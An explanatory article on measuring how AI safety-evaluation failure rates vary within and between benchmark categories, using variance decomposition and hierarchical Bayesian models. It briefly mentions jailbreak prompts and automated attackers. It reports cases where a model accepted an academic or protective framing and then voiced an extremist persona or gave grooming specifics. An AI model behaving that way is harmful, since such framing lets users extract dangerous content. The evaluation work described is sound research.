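# Do AI failure rates vary more within evaluation categories or between them? Hierarchical Bayesian estimation and variance decomposition

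## What are a failure rate and an evaluation category?

A safety evaluation of a large language model measures how often the model complies with requests it should refuse or redirect, such as a request for help with fraud. The *failure rate* is the fraction of responses that break the rule under test. Testers usually sort the requests by subject into *evaluation categories*, such as hate speech, self-harm or violent crime, and publish an average failure rate for each category or for all of them together.

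Suppose a model fails in 5% of its responses to requests about fraud. It may fail 5% of the time on every such request, or it may fail every time on one request in twenty and never on the rest. The average is the same, but in the second case the failures come from a few requests that somebody could find and study. The statistical question is whether failure rates differ more between categories or between requests in the same category. A table of category averages shows a developer nearly everything about where the model is weak if most of the variation is between categories, but it leaves out most of the variation if requests in the same category differ more.

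No published study appears to have measured all the levels together for the safety failures of a complete benchmark (a fixed set of test requests that many testers share), so the answer has to come from partial evidence. Rare failures are harder to measure because if a model fails once in several hundred responses, a handful of responses to each request will mostly show no failures. Statisticians therefore use hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate each request's failure rate partly from the rates of similar requests.

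### Draws, prompts and judges

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3n E4B, on the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench 2024, a public safety benchmark. A prompt is the text of a request. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a compliant answer the next. They therefore sent every prompt to each model five times and then, in a separate run, 150 times. Each response is one *draw*, and the longer run produced 854,100 draws per model.

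Such data have three levels. The lowest is the draw, which either passes or fails. The next is the prompt, which has a *prompt failure rate*, the probability that a single draw for that prompt fails. We can't observe this rate directly. One failure in five draws gives an estimate of 20%, but a prompt with a true rate of 5% or 50% could easily produce the same count. The highest level is the category, and its *category failure rate* is the average of the failure rates of its prompts.

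Qwen's overall failure rate in the longer run was 7.54%. All the failures came from 1,554 prompts, which on average failed in about 28% of their draws. The other 4,140 prompts produced no failures in 150 draws, although some would presumably fail with more draws.

A model's failure rate depends on the settings under which it is tested. These include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document in which the developer reports its tests of the new model, reports an elevenfold difference between two system prompt settings. On single harmful requests, the model failed 5.33% of the time without a system prompt and 0.47% of the time with the one that Anthropic uses on its consumer site.

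Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. People cannot read 854,100 responses, so testers use a *judge*, usually a second language model that labels each draw according to a written rubric. The rubric can count more than unsafe responses as failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used prompts from the same benchmark and counted every response as a failure unless the judge labelled it safe and coherent, so gibberish and responses labelled "unknown" also counted. Anthropic counts a response as harmless if it did not facilitate the requested harm, but calls its own grading "deliberately conservative". Many of the responses it flagged in this round actively discouraged drug use but failed because they went on to give procedural detail. Judges also make mistakes. In the 150-draw test, one author scored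 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them, so the measured failure rate partly reflects the judge's errors.

### What a category label records

Zeng and colleagues derived the categories of AIR-Bench 2024 from government regulations and company policies. The finest tier has 314 labels with about 18 prompts each, and coarser tiers group these labels together. Broadwater used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 categories in a middle tier. When two prompts have different fine labels but share a coarse one, the difference between their failure rates counts as variation between categories at the fine tier and within a category at the coarse tier. A report that most variation lies within or between categories therefore has to name the tier.

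AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is far coarser, with 12 hazard categories that include hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), version 1.0 combined the verdicts of several judge models, but since version 1.2 the benchmark has used a single evaluator that MLCommons trained. A category's score can therefore change between versions even if the tested models behave the same.

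In both benchmarks, the label records the subject of a request, not why a model fails on it, so the same weakness can appear under several labels. For example, Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 was slightly more willing than an earlier model to voice an extremist persona when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. In some long conversations about child safety, the model also accepted an academic or protective framing and then gave specifics about grooming tactics. A table organized by subject lists these failures separately, under violent extremism and child safety, even though users exploited much the same weakness in both.

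One label can also cover very different tasks. Anthropic's new test for influence operations has sixteen scenarios. In some, the simulated user asks for networks of fictitious citizens to post on live platforms. In others, the requests look like ordinary office work, such as debugging code or editing copy, and the deceptive purpose becomes clear only over several turns. A model is unlikely to fail on all of these at the same rate.

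Failure rates within a category also depend on the form of the test. On single requests about suicide and self-harm, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed 0.70% of the time. In long simulated conversations on the same subject, it behaved inappropriately in 40% of cases (± 14 percentage points). The two tests use different criteria, so not all of the gap reflects a difference in the model's behavior. Still, a reader can learn little from a "self-harm failure rate" of 0.7% without knowing how it was measured.

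### What developers report

Anthropic tests single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages and publishes one overall rate. For Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, that rate was 94.67% harmless, with a margin of 0.73 points. Some areas, including child safety and self-harm, also get their own rates, while others appear only in the commentary. Anthropic attributes most of the decline since the previous model, Claude Opus 5, to requests about illegal substances, but gives no rate for them when discussing the decline. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described another slight decline and attributed it mainly to the same subject. The card for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also has a section on harmlessness tests.

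The margins are the only sign of uncertainty in these tables. Anthropic does not define them in the captions or give the number of draws per prompt there. If they are ordinary 95% intervals for independent responses, the margin for Fable 5.1 corresponds to about 3,600 responses, and the 0.16-point margin for Opus 5 in the same table corresponds to about 53,000. Either Anthropic collected far fewer responses from Fable 5.1, the newer model, or it computed the two margins in different ways, and an outsider cannot tell which. The design of the influence-operations test is clearer, with ten conversations for each of the sixteen scenarios. But Anthropic grades long conversations by a rubric specific to each risk area and warns against comparing the scores across categories, so the scores cannot be used as they stand to measure variation between categories.

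OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks its main results down by category. It reports the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the response and the model's actions stay within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI took the prompts from real conversations and chose ones its existing models had handled badly, so each category average describes hard cases. OpenAI says the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". For a fixed set of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's training to refuse, OpenAI adds 95% confidence intervals. In a further test, an automated attacker gets several attempts, and the model succeeds only if it withstands every one. That score depends on the number of attempts as well as on the model, so it is not comparable with an average over single draws.

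Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) uses a third format, giving automated safety scores as percentage increases or decreases against an earlier model. A two-point improvement could mean that failures fell from 3% to 1% or from 30% to 28%. Much of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a different kind of result, namely whether the model has reached set levels of dangerous capability in areas such as biological weapons and hacking.

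An overall failure rate, a category rate and a change since the last model don't show how failures are spread across the prompts in a category. Most public benchmarks don't show this either. Broadwater says they usually draw one to three responses per prompt, often at temperature zero, where a model gives its most likely answer and much of the randomness is hidden. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found that two, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, had intervals that reflect the choice of test items. None of the ten separated the variation due to prompt wording or temperature from the rest.

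### Variance, prior and posterior

*Variance* measures spread as the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. For example, if a category has four prompts with failure rates of 0%, 0%, 0% and 40%, the mean is 10%. Three rates are 0.1 below the mean and one is 0.3 above it, so the variance is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09)/4 = 0.03. If all four prompts in another category fail 10% of the time, the mean is the same but the variance is zero. This is *rate variance*, the variance of prompt failure rates. *Outcome variance* is the variance of single draws, with a failure scored as 1 and a pass as 0. It is the same for both categories, because a single draw from a randomly chosen prompt has a 10% chance of failure in either one, which gives a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A claim that some percentage of "the variance" lies within categories therefore means little unless its author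 specifies which variance.

A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes what an analyst believes about an unknown quantity before seeing data on it. Suppose earlier tests suggest that nine in ten prompts of a certain kind have a failure rate of 1% and one in ten has a failure rate of 30%. For a new prompt of this kind, the analyst would start with a 90% chance that its rate is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%, and would expect the first draw to fail with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 3.9%. In real analyses, the prior is generally spread smoothly over all rates between 0 and 1. In a hierarchical model, the results for the other prompts determine much of the prior's shape, so it relies less on guesswork.

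The *posterior* is the distribution the analyst gets by updating the prior with the data. To compute it, the analyst multiplies the prior probability of each possible rate by the probability of the observed draws under that rate, then rescales the products to add up to one. Suppose none of five draws from the new prompt fails. The probability of this is 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951 if the rate is 1%, and 0.70⁵ ≈ 0.168 if it is 30%. The products are 0.856 and 0.017, so the probability that the prompt is a bad one drops from 10% to about 2%. Its expected failure rate is 1.6%, compared with a raw rate of zero. If one of the five draws had failed, the probability of a bad prompt would have risen to about 45% and the expected rate to 14%, which is below the raw rate of 20%.

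### Where rates vary and where harm lies

Variation in failure rates does not show which prompts and categories cause the most harm. It measures how far the failure rates of prompts and categories are from their averages, and a prompt that nobody outside a laboratory will ever send counts as much as one that thousands of people send every day. Expected harm also depends on how often people make a request and how bad the consequences of a failure would be. A category might therefore contribute almost nothing to the variance of failure rates and still account for most of the expected harm.

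## How can variation in failures be divided among categories, prompts and repeated responses?

Suppose a tester picks a category at random, then a prompt in that category, and sends the prompt to the model once. Whether the response fails depends on the category, the prompt, and random variation in the model's response. The *law of total variance*, a standard result in probability theory, divides the variance of the outcome exactly among these three sources.

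### The law of total variance

Let Y be 1 if the draw fails and 0 if it passes. Let p be the failure rate of the chosen prompt, r the failure rate of its category c, and m the overall failure rate. The distance of a single outcome from the overall rate is then a sum of three steps:

Y − m = (Y − p) + (p − r) + (r − m)

The variance of Y is the average of this distance squared. Squaring the sum gives the square of each step plus cross products such as (Y − p)(p − r), and the cross products all average zero. For a given prompt, p − r is a fixed number and Y − p averages zero over repeated draws, so their product averages zero too. Likewise, r − m is fixed for a given category, and p − r averages zero over its prompts. Only the squares are left:

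Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p|c)] + Var(E[p|c])

Here E stands for an average and the vertical bar for "given". E[p(1 − p)] is the part due to repeated responses. A prompt that fails half the time contributes 0.25 to this average, and a prompt that always or never fails contributes 0. E[Var(p|c)] is the variance of prompt failure rates inside a category, averaged over the categories. Var(E[p|c]) is the variance of the category failure rates. The last two parts add up to the rate variance, and the *within-category share* is E[Var(p|c)] divided by the rate variance.

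*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) proves a two-part form of the law in the same way and applies it to stars. One part of the variance in their masses is associated with brightness, and the other is the variance among stars of equal brightness. The second part includes both real differences in mass and measurement noise, and better instruments reduce only the noise.

The total variance is always m(1 − m), where m is the average failure rate, so two tests with the same average can differ only in how that variance is divided. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example from ordinary question answering. A set of language models scored about 83% on each of two tasks, word problems about small tables and questions about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on any single question, but their performance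 varied more between questions.

Other researchers have applied the law at different levels. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into "data variance" among questions and "prediction variance" among repeated answers to one question. When he compared pairs of models on the same questions, the prediction variance was usually larger. That result does not carry over to a single model's failure rate, because subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the question difficulty they share. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the difficulty of an item, the effect of rewording it, and the variation from run to run. It also shows that this split is equivalent to a nested analysis of variance, a classical method for data in which each small group belongs to one larger group. Its main results include run-to-run variation in the rewording part,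 so it describes that part as an upper bound on the effect of rewording.

A safety test with one response per prompt has a similar problem. Every prompt shows a failure rate of either 0% or 100%, so the tester cannot tell a prompt that always fails from one that failed by chance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives this as the statistical reason for repeated trials.

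### An example with ten categories

Imagine a benchmark with ten categories of 100 prompts each. Some prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. Nine of the categories have two failing prompts each, so each has a failure rate of 1%. The tenth has ten failing prompts, so its rate is 5%. The overall rate is 1.4%.

The three parts follow directly:

- **Repeated responses.** The 28 failing prompts each have a draw variance of 0.25 and the other 972 have none. The average over all 1,000 prompts is 0.028 × 0.25 = 0.00700.
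- **Prompts within categories.** In a category with two failing prompts, the average squared rate is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. Subtracting the square of the category's mean, 0.0001, leaves a variance of 0.0049. The same calculation gives 0.0225 for the tenth category, and the average over all ten is 0.00666.
- **Categories.** Nine category rates are 0.004 below the overall rate and one is 0.036 above it. The average squared distance is 0.000144.

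| Source of variation | Variance | Share of outcome variance | Share of rate variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated responses | 0.00700 | 50.7% | not included |
| Prompts within categories | 0.00666 | 48.2% | 97.9% |
| Categories | 0.000144 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Total | 0.013804 | 100% | 100% |

The total equals 0.014 × 0.986, as it should. About 98% of the rate variance lies within categories, but the category labels are still useful. The worst category has five times the failure rate of any other and produces 5 of every 14 failures from a tenth of the prompts, so a developer who fixed that category alone would remove 36% of the failures.

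This is because variance squares each distance from the overall rate. The worst category is 3.6 percentage points above that rate, while a failing prompt is 48.6 points above it, or 13.5 times as far, so it counts about 180 times as much. A within-category share of 98% means that the category label is a poor guide to an individual prompt's failure rate. Even in the worst category, nine prompts in ten never fail. Failure rates can still differ considerably between categories.

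### Intraclass correlation

Statisticians often report such a split as an *intraclass correlation*, the correlation between two observations from the same group. It equals the fraction of the total variance that lies between groups. Two draws from different, independently chosen prompts in the same category are independent given that category. They covary only because they share a category rate, so their covariance is the variance of that rate, Var(E[p|c]). Dividing by the total variance, Var(Y), gives the correlation. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* derives the same ratio for medical data under the stated condition that observations are independent given the group.

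In *Partitioning variation in multilevel models*, Goldstein, Browne and Rasbash (2002) illustrate the measure with the exam scores of 4,059 children in 65 London schools. After adjusting for an earlier reading test, they estimated a variance of 0.092 between schools and 0.563 among children in the same school. Schools therefore account for 0.092/0.655, or 14%, of the remaining variance, and the adjusted scores of two children at the same school have a correlation of 0.14.

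With three levels there are two intraclass correlations. In the ten-category example, two draws from the same prompt share both a category and a prompt, so their correlation is (0.00666 + 0.000144)/0.013804 = 0.49. Two draws that share only a category have a correlation of 0.000144/0.013804 = 0.010. Before any testing, a draw has a 1.4% chance of failing. After one failure, another draw from the same prompt has a 50% chance of failing, and a draw from another randomly chosen prompt in the same category has a 2.4% chance.

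Medical researchers use the same pair of correlations to plan trials. In *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, Martin, Girling and colleagues (2016) studied diabetes patients at 430 British general practices. They distinguish the correlation between two patients at the same practice in the same period from the correlation when the periods differ. They also give the *design effect*, the factor by which correlation between observations increases the required sample size. For groups of size k with correlation ρ, it is 1 + (k − 1)ρ. For five draws per prompt with a correlation of 0.49, the design effect is about 3. If the prompts are a random sample of possible requests, five draws from each prompt give about as much information on the overall rate as 1.7 draws from separate prompts.

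### How rarity affects the shares

The category part of the outcome variance in the example is only 1%, and much of the reason is simply that failures are rare. Divide each category's failure rate by the overall rate m to get its *relative risk*. Relative risks average 1, and their variance v measures how unequal the categories are, regardless of how common failures are. The category rates are m times the relative risks, so their variance is m²v. As a fraction of the outcome variance this is

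m²v / [m(1 − m)] = mv/(1 − m)

This fraction approaches zero as m does, even if the categories remain just as unequal in relative terms. This happens because the variance between categories shrinks with the square of the failure rate, whereas the outcome variance shrinks roughly in proportion to the rate.

In the example, the relative risks are 0.71 for nine categories and 3.57 for the tenth, so v = 0.73. If all the category rates were ten times higher, at 10% and 50%, differences between categories would account for 12% of the outcome variance, compared with 0.1% if the rates were a tenth of their original values. In all three cases, the worst category has five times the failure rate of the others and 36% of the failures.

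The same effect appears in hospital data. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* lists the prevalence and intraclass correlation of various pregnancy complications. Severe hypertension, at 18.3%, has a correlation of 0.334, while uterine rupture, at 0.3%, has one of 0.005. Solving the formula for v gives about 1.5 for hypertension and 1.7 for rupture, so the relative differences between centers may be just as large for both, despite the gap between their correlations. The estimate for rupture is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for its correlation runs from below 0.001 to 0.011. Smaller relative differences between centers also lower the correlation. Placental abruption, at 5.7%, has a correlation of 0.016 and an implied v of only about 0.3.

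The share of rate variance does not automatically decline in this way. Suppose a developer makes every failing prompt in the ten-category example ten times less likely to fail, from 50% of the time to 5%. Differences between rates shrink by a factor of ten, so variances of rates shrink by a factor of 100. Differences between categories still account for 2.1% of the rate variance, although their share of the outcome variance drops from 1% to 0.1%.

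The share can still change if failures become rarer in a different way. Suppose the failing prompts still fail half the time but are a tenth as common, at two per thousand in nine categories and ten per thousand in the last. The overall rate is again 0.14%, but differences between categories now account for only 0.2% of the rate variance, because the remaining failing prompts are further from the average relative to its size. Two models with the same overall rate and the same relative risks by category can therefore have very different within-category shares, depending on whether their failures come from many prompts that fail occasionally or a few that fail often.

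### The log-odds scale

Statisticians often model a probability p on the scale of its *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A failure rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% has −2.9 and 1% has −4.6. Since log-odds have no upper or lower limit, a model can add a category effect and a prompt effect to an overall level without predicting a rate below 0% or above 100%. If the effects are independent, their variances also add.

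The ten-category example doesn't work on this scale as it stands, because a prompt that never fails has log-odds of minus infinity. A workable example is a benchmark where category effects and prompt effects within each category follow normal distributions. The category effects have a variance of 1 and the prompt effects a variance of 4, so their standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are 1 and 2.

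To include the repeated responses, statisticians need a variance for a single draw on the same scale. Goldstein and colleagues describe the usual convention, which gives each draw a hidden score equal to the prompt's log-odds plus random noise. The draw fails if its score is above zero. If the noise follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, the draw fails with exactly the probability that the prompt's log-odds imply. The variance for a single draw is then the variance of that distribution, π²/3, or about 3.29.

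The total variance is then 1 + 4 + 3.29 = 8.29. Categories account for 12% of it (1/8.29), prompts for 48% and repeated responses for 40%. Leaving out the variance from repeated responses, as in rate variance, raises the categories' share to 20% (1/5).

Reports of such models often use "intraclass correlation" for two different quantities. The first is one level's share of the total variance. *Complex Multilevel Modelling of the Individual, Household and Regional Level Variability*, a study of undernutrition among Ethiopian children, gives this share separately for regions and for households. In the present example, the share for prompts is 4/8.29 = 48%. The second quantity is the correlation between the hidden scores of two draws from the same prompt. It is (1 + 4)/8.29 = 60%, which includes the category variance because the two draws also share a category.

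Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, and adding 2 multiplies them by 7.4. For rare failures, odds and probabilities are almost the same. So if a prompt would fail 1% of the time in an average category, it would fail about 2.7% of the time in a category one standard deviation worse. If the average prompt in a category fails 1% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation worse fails about 7% of the time.

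### Why shares on different scales do not compare

The 12% and 20% above depend only on the standard deviations, so they are the same whether the model fails constantly or almost never. To get the corresponding shares on the probability scale, we have to fix the overall level, convert each log-odds value to a failure rate and recompute the variances. The table shows the results, calculated by numerical integration, for median prompts with failure rates of 50% and 0.25% (a log-odds value of −6).

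| Variance used as the base | Categories' share, median prompt at 50% | Categories' share, median prompt at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, with draws at 3.29 | 12% | 12% |
| Log-odds, without draws | 20% | 20% |
| Outcome variance | 8% | 1.6% |
| Rate variance | 18% | 8% |

All the figures in one column describe the same model. Two analysts who agree about every prompt could therefore report that categories account for very different shares of the variation, one a fifth and the other less than a fiftieth.

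There are two reasons for the gap. One is that equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability. Going from 0.1% to 1% is about the same distance in log-odds as going from 50% to 91%, but the probability rises by 0.9 points in the first case and 41 in the second. When failures are rare, the variance in rates therefore depends mostly on the few prompts that fail often, while on the log-odds scale the difference between prompts at 0.01% and 0.1% counts about as much as that between 1% and 9%. The few prompts that fail often also raise the average, so the overall failure rate in the second column is 1.9%, nearly eight times the median prompt's rate. *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) warns biologists about this effect, which is a consequence of Jensen's inequality, because the average of transformed values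 generally differs from the transformed average.

The other reason is the fixed 3.29 for repeated responses. Nakagawa and colleagues show that 1/[p(1 − p)] approximates the actual randomness of a draw on the log-odds scale. This value is lowest at a failure rate of 50%, where it is 4, and rises to about 72 at 1.4%. Using 3.29 assumes the same randomness at every failure rate, which makes the groups' share of the variance look larger than it is on the probability scale. In their worked example, with simulated beetles of two colors in roughly equal numbers, populations accounted for 22.6% of the variance with the fixed value and 19.5% with 1/[p(1 − p)]. If one color made up only 1.4% of the beetles and the other variances stayed the same, the second figure would fall to about 1.4%, while the first would not change.

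Goldstein and colleagues found the same pattern in survey data on Conservative voting in the 1983 British election. Overall, respondents' groups accounted for 3.4% of the variance by two methods on the probability scale and 4.1% by the hidden-score method. For respondents with left-wing views, whose predicted chance of voting Conservative was 7.6%, the two probability-scale methods gave only about 1%. A shortcut that treats the 0s and 1s as normally distributed gave 2.6%, so it is a poor choice for rare events.

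The University of Bristol's *Partitioning variation across levels* advises choosing the scale according to its purpose. The hidden-score method makes sense if a pass or fail comes from a cut-off on a continuous scale, as with an exam mark. For voting, the paper favours the probability scale over an imagined "propensity" to vote Conservative. Safety failures fall somewhere between these cases. A hidden score is easy to imagine if a judge rates how harmful a response is and applies a threshold, but it is less natural if the model either refuses or complies. Rate variance on the probability scale comes closer to showing a developer where the failures are. The log-odds scale is better for comparing relative differences when all the rates are low. Sample-size calculations need the probability scale, and Martin and colleagues warn specifically against putting a hidden-score correlation into the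 design-effect formula.

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by reporting standard deviations instead of shares. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, recommends this for comparing sources of variation, with an uncertainty interval for each. He applies it to the time signals take to reach internet sites, measured on a logarithmic scale, where a standard deviation of 0.20 means differences of roughly 20%. Standard deviations also undo the squaring that makes small differences look negligible. In the ten-category example, the variance among prompts in the same category is 46 times the variance between categories, but the standard deviations are 8.2 and 1.2 percentage points, a ratio of about 7. Unlike a share, the standard deviation between categories stays the same if the prompts within them become more varied.

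### Tested prompts and untested ones

All the figures for the ten categories describe the 1,000 prompts in the benchmark. If those prompts are a sample of the many requests people could make, some of the difference between category averages is due to which prompts happened to be included. Gelman calls the variance of the existing items the finite-population variance and the variance in the larger group they come from the superpopulation variance. NIST similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions.

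In a nested experiment from Gelman's paper, engineers apply four treatments to 20 machines, five per treatment, and measure each machine six times. The uncertainty in a treatment's average must be estimated from the differences among its five machines, because treating all 30 measurements as independent would understate it. Categories, prompts and repeated responses are nested in the same way, so extra responses to the same prompts cannot make up for a small number of prompts.

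In the ten-category example, randomly choosing 100 prompts per category would alone produce a variance of about 0.0067/100 = 0.000067 between category averages. The observed variance is 0.00016 when dividing by nine instead of ten, as is usual for a sample. Subtracting the chance component leaves about 0.00009, so categories account for an estimated 1.4% of the superpopulation rate variance, not 2.1%. This estimate is still rough because there are only ten categories and one is very different from the rest.

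The correction matters more when categories are small. If someone assigned N prompts to C categories at random, the categories would still account for (C − 1)/(N − 1) of the variance in prompt failure rates on average. That share is 0.9% for ten categories of 100 prompts each. It is 5.5% for AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts and 314 categories at its finest level, so a category share of 5% at that level would be no evidence that the categories are related to failure.

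## How does a hierarchical Bayesian model estimate rare failure rates?

Dividing the variance requires a failure rate for every prompt, and testers can only estimate those rates. The simplest estimate, the raw proportion of draws that fail, is unreliable when failures are rare. If a prompt passes 100 independent draws, its raw failure rate is zero. The usual formula for the standard error, √[p(1 − p)/n], also gives zero, wrongly implying that the prompt can never fail. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all 100 draws, and one that fails 3% of the time has a 5% chance.

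The *rule of three* generalizes this. A prompt with failure rate p passes n draws in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n draws can therefore rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. The limit is 3% after 100 draws and 2% after 150.

The standard formula is still unreliable when there are only a few failures. For 3 failures in 100 draws, it gives a 95% interval from −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible negative rates. *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that such error bars work for benchmarks with thousands of examples but not for small, specialized ones. When failures are rare, even a thousand draws can be too few, because at a rate of 0.1% they contain one failure on average.

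### The beta-binomial model

A Bayesian analysis combines the draws with a prior. For a failure rate, the most convenient prior is a *beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b). Its height at each rate p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). The probability of k failures in n draws is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so the posterior mean is

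(a + k)/(a + b + n)

The prior thus has the same effect as a + b earlier draws, a of which failed.

Suppose similar prompts suggest a prior of Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%. If a new prompt passes all 100 draws, its estimated failure rate is 1/200, or 0.5%. If it fails 3 times in 100, the estimate is 4/200, or 2%, compared with a raw rate of 3%. If it has only 20 draws and passes them all, the estimate is 1/120, or 0.83%.

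Each of these estimates lies between the raw rate and the prior mean of 1%. This pull towards the group average is called *shrinkage*. The raw rate gets a weight of n/(n + a + b), which is one half for 100 draws and one sixth for 20, so an estimate based on fewer draws stays closer to the average.

After 100 passes, the posterior also gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 1.5%, about half the limit from the rule of three. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the limit would be 2.9%. The narrower interval comes entirely from the assumption that most prompts of this kind rarely fail, so the analyst needs evidence for that assumption.

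### Learning the prior from the other prompts

A hierarchical model gets that evidence from the rest of the benchmark. Suppose 1,000 prompts with ten draws each produce 100 failures in total, an overall rate of 1%. If every prompt had a failure rate of 1%, about 4 prompts would fail more than once. If the rates instead followed Beta(0.05, 4.95), which has the same mean but is far more spread out, about 23 would. The model can therefore use the number of prompts that fail more than once to estimate how much the rates differ, even though ten draws are too few to estimate any one prompt's rate precisely.

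The *beta-binomial model* makes this comparison for every possible a and b. It gives the probability of each failure count when the prompts' rates follow a beta distribution. The analyst looks for values of a and b that make the observed counts likely, and those values determine the shrinkage. If all prompts share one rate, the estimate is 1% for every prompt, whatever its own result. Under Beta(0.05, 4.95), the failure rate of a prompt with no failures in ten draws is estimated at 0.3%, compared with 7% for a prompt with one failure and 20% for a prompt with three.

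An analyst can pick the best-fitting a and b and treat them as known, a shortcut called *empirical Bayes*. A fully Bayesian analysis puts priors on a and b and averages over the plausible pairs. Its intervals are wider because they include the uncertainty about how much the rates differ.

*Beyond the Singular* (2025) models any benchmark with repeated responses by giving each prompt its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution. This model has two levels, responses and prompts, so comparing variation within and between categories requires a third level for categories.

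### Adding categories

The three-level model adds category and prompt effects in log-odds. For a prompt with n draws, y failures and a failure rate of p, it is

y ~ Binomial(n, p)

log[p/(1 − p)] = μ + u + w

u ~ Normal(0, τ), w ~ Normal(0, σ)

The symbol "~" means "has the distribution". μ is the overall level, u is an effect that all prompts in a category share, and w is the prompt's own effect. The standard deviation τ measures how much categories differ, and σ measures how much prompts differ within a category.

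If μ = −5, with τ = 1 and σ = 2 as in the earlier log-odds example, the typical prompt in a typical category fails 0.7% of the time. A prompt one standard deviation worse than typical for its category, in a category one standard deviation worse than typical, fails 12% of the time.

The model estimates all these quantities together, so each prompt's result affects the estimates for the others. A failure on one fraud prompt raises the estimated rate most for that prompt, less for other fraud prompts, and least for prompts in other categories. How far the effect spreads depends on τ and σ. If τ is close to zero, the fraud label adds little information and the model treats all prompts almost as one group.

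The prompt level also prevents overconfidence in a category's rate. With the correlation of 0.49 from the ten-category example, 2,700 draws (150 for each of 18 prompts) give only about as much information as 37 independent draws. A model that added up all the failures in a category and treated the draws as independent would give a much too narrow interval.

### Choosing the priors

The analyst still has to choose priors for μ, τ and σ. A prior that looks neutral in log-odds can be extreme as a failure rate. If μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the prior implies a 65% chance that the typical prompt fails less than 1% or more than 99% of the time. For a safety test, a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 is more sensible, since it puts the typical rate between about 0.1% and 26% with 95% probability.

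The prior for τ is harder to choose because the evidence about τ comes from the number of categories, not the number of draws. Suppose a tester knew every category effect exactly and found a standard deviation of 1 among them, with σ known to be 2. The table shows the standard 95% intervals for τ and for the categories' share of the variance in log-odds failure rates.

| Number of categories | Interval for τ | Interval for the categories' share |
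|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 8% to 67% |
| 12, as in AILuminate | 0.71 to 1.70 | 11% to 42% |
| 314, as in the finest tier of AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.93 to 1.08 | 18% to 23% |

With five categories, the data are consistent with almost any split of the variation within and between categories, so the result depends heavily on the prior. More draws or prompts would not help, because the example already assumes perfect knowledge of the five categories.

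Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, warned against the inverse-gamma prior for the variance, which was a popular and supposedly neutral default. For example, an inverse-gamma with both parameters equal to 1 gives less than a 2% chance that τ is below 0.5. An analyst who used it with a handful of categories would tend to find differences between the categories even if few existed. Gelman recommended a uniform prior on the standard deviation itself or, when there are few groups, a half-t distribution, which is the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails.

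The recommended priors differ in how much probability they give to large values of τ. With a scale of 1, the half-Cauchy, which has the heaviest tails of the half-t priors in common use, gives a 20% chance that τ exceeds 3, while the half-normal gives 0.3%. A τ of 3 would mean that the odds of failure are 20 times higher in a category one standard deviation worse than average. In a blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), Gelman wrote that he and his colleagues had come to favor the half-normal with a scale of 1.

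*Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) describes another strategy, giving extra weight to small variances when wrongly finding large differences would be a serious mistake. In safety testing, overlooking a bad category is usually the worse mistake, so this strategy is hard to justify. With few categories, the analyst should fit the model under several reasonable priors and publish the share under each.

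### Sampling from the posterior and checking the fit

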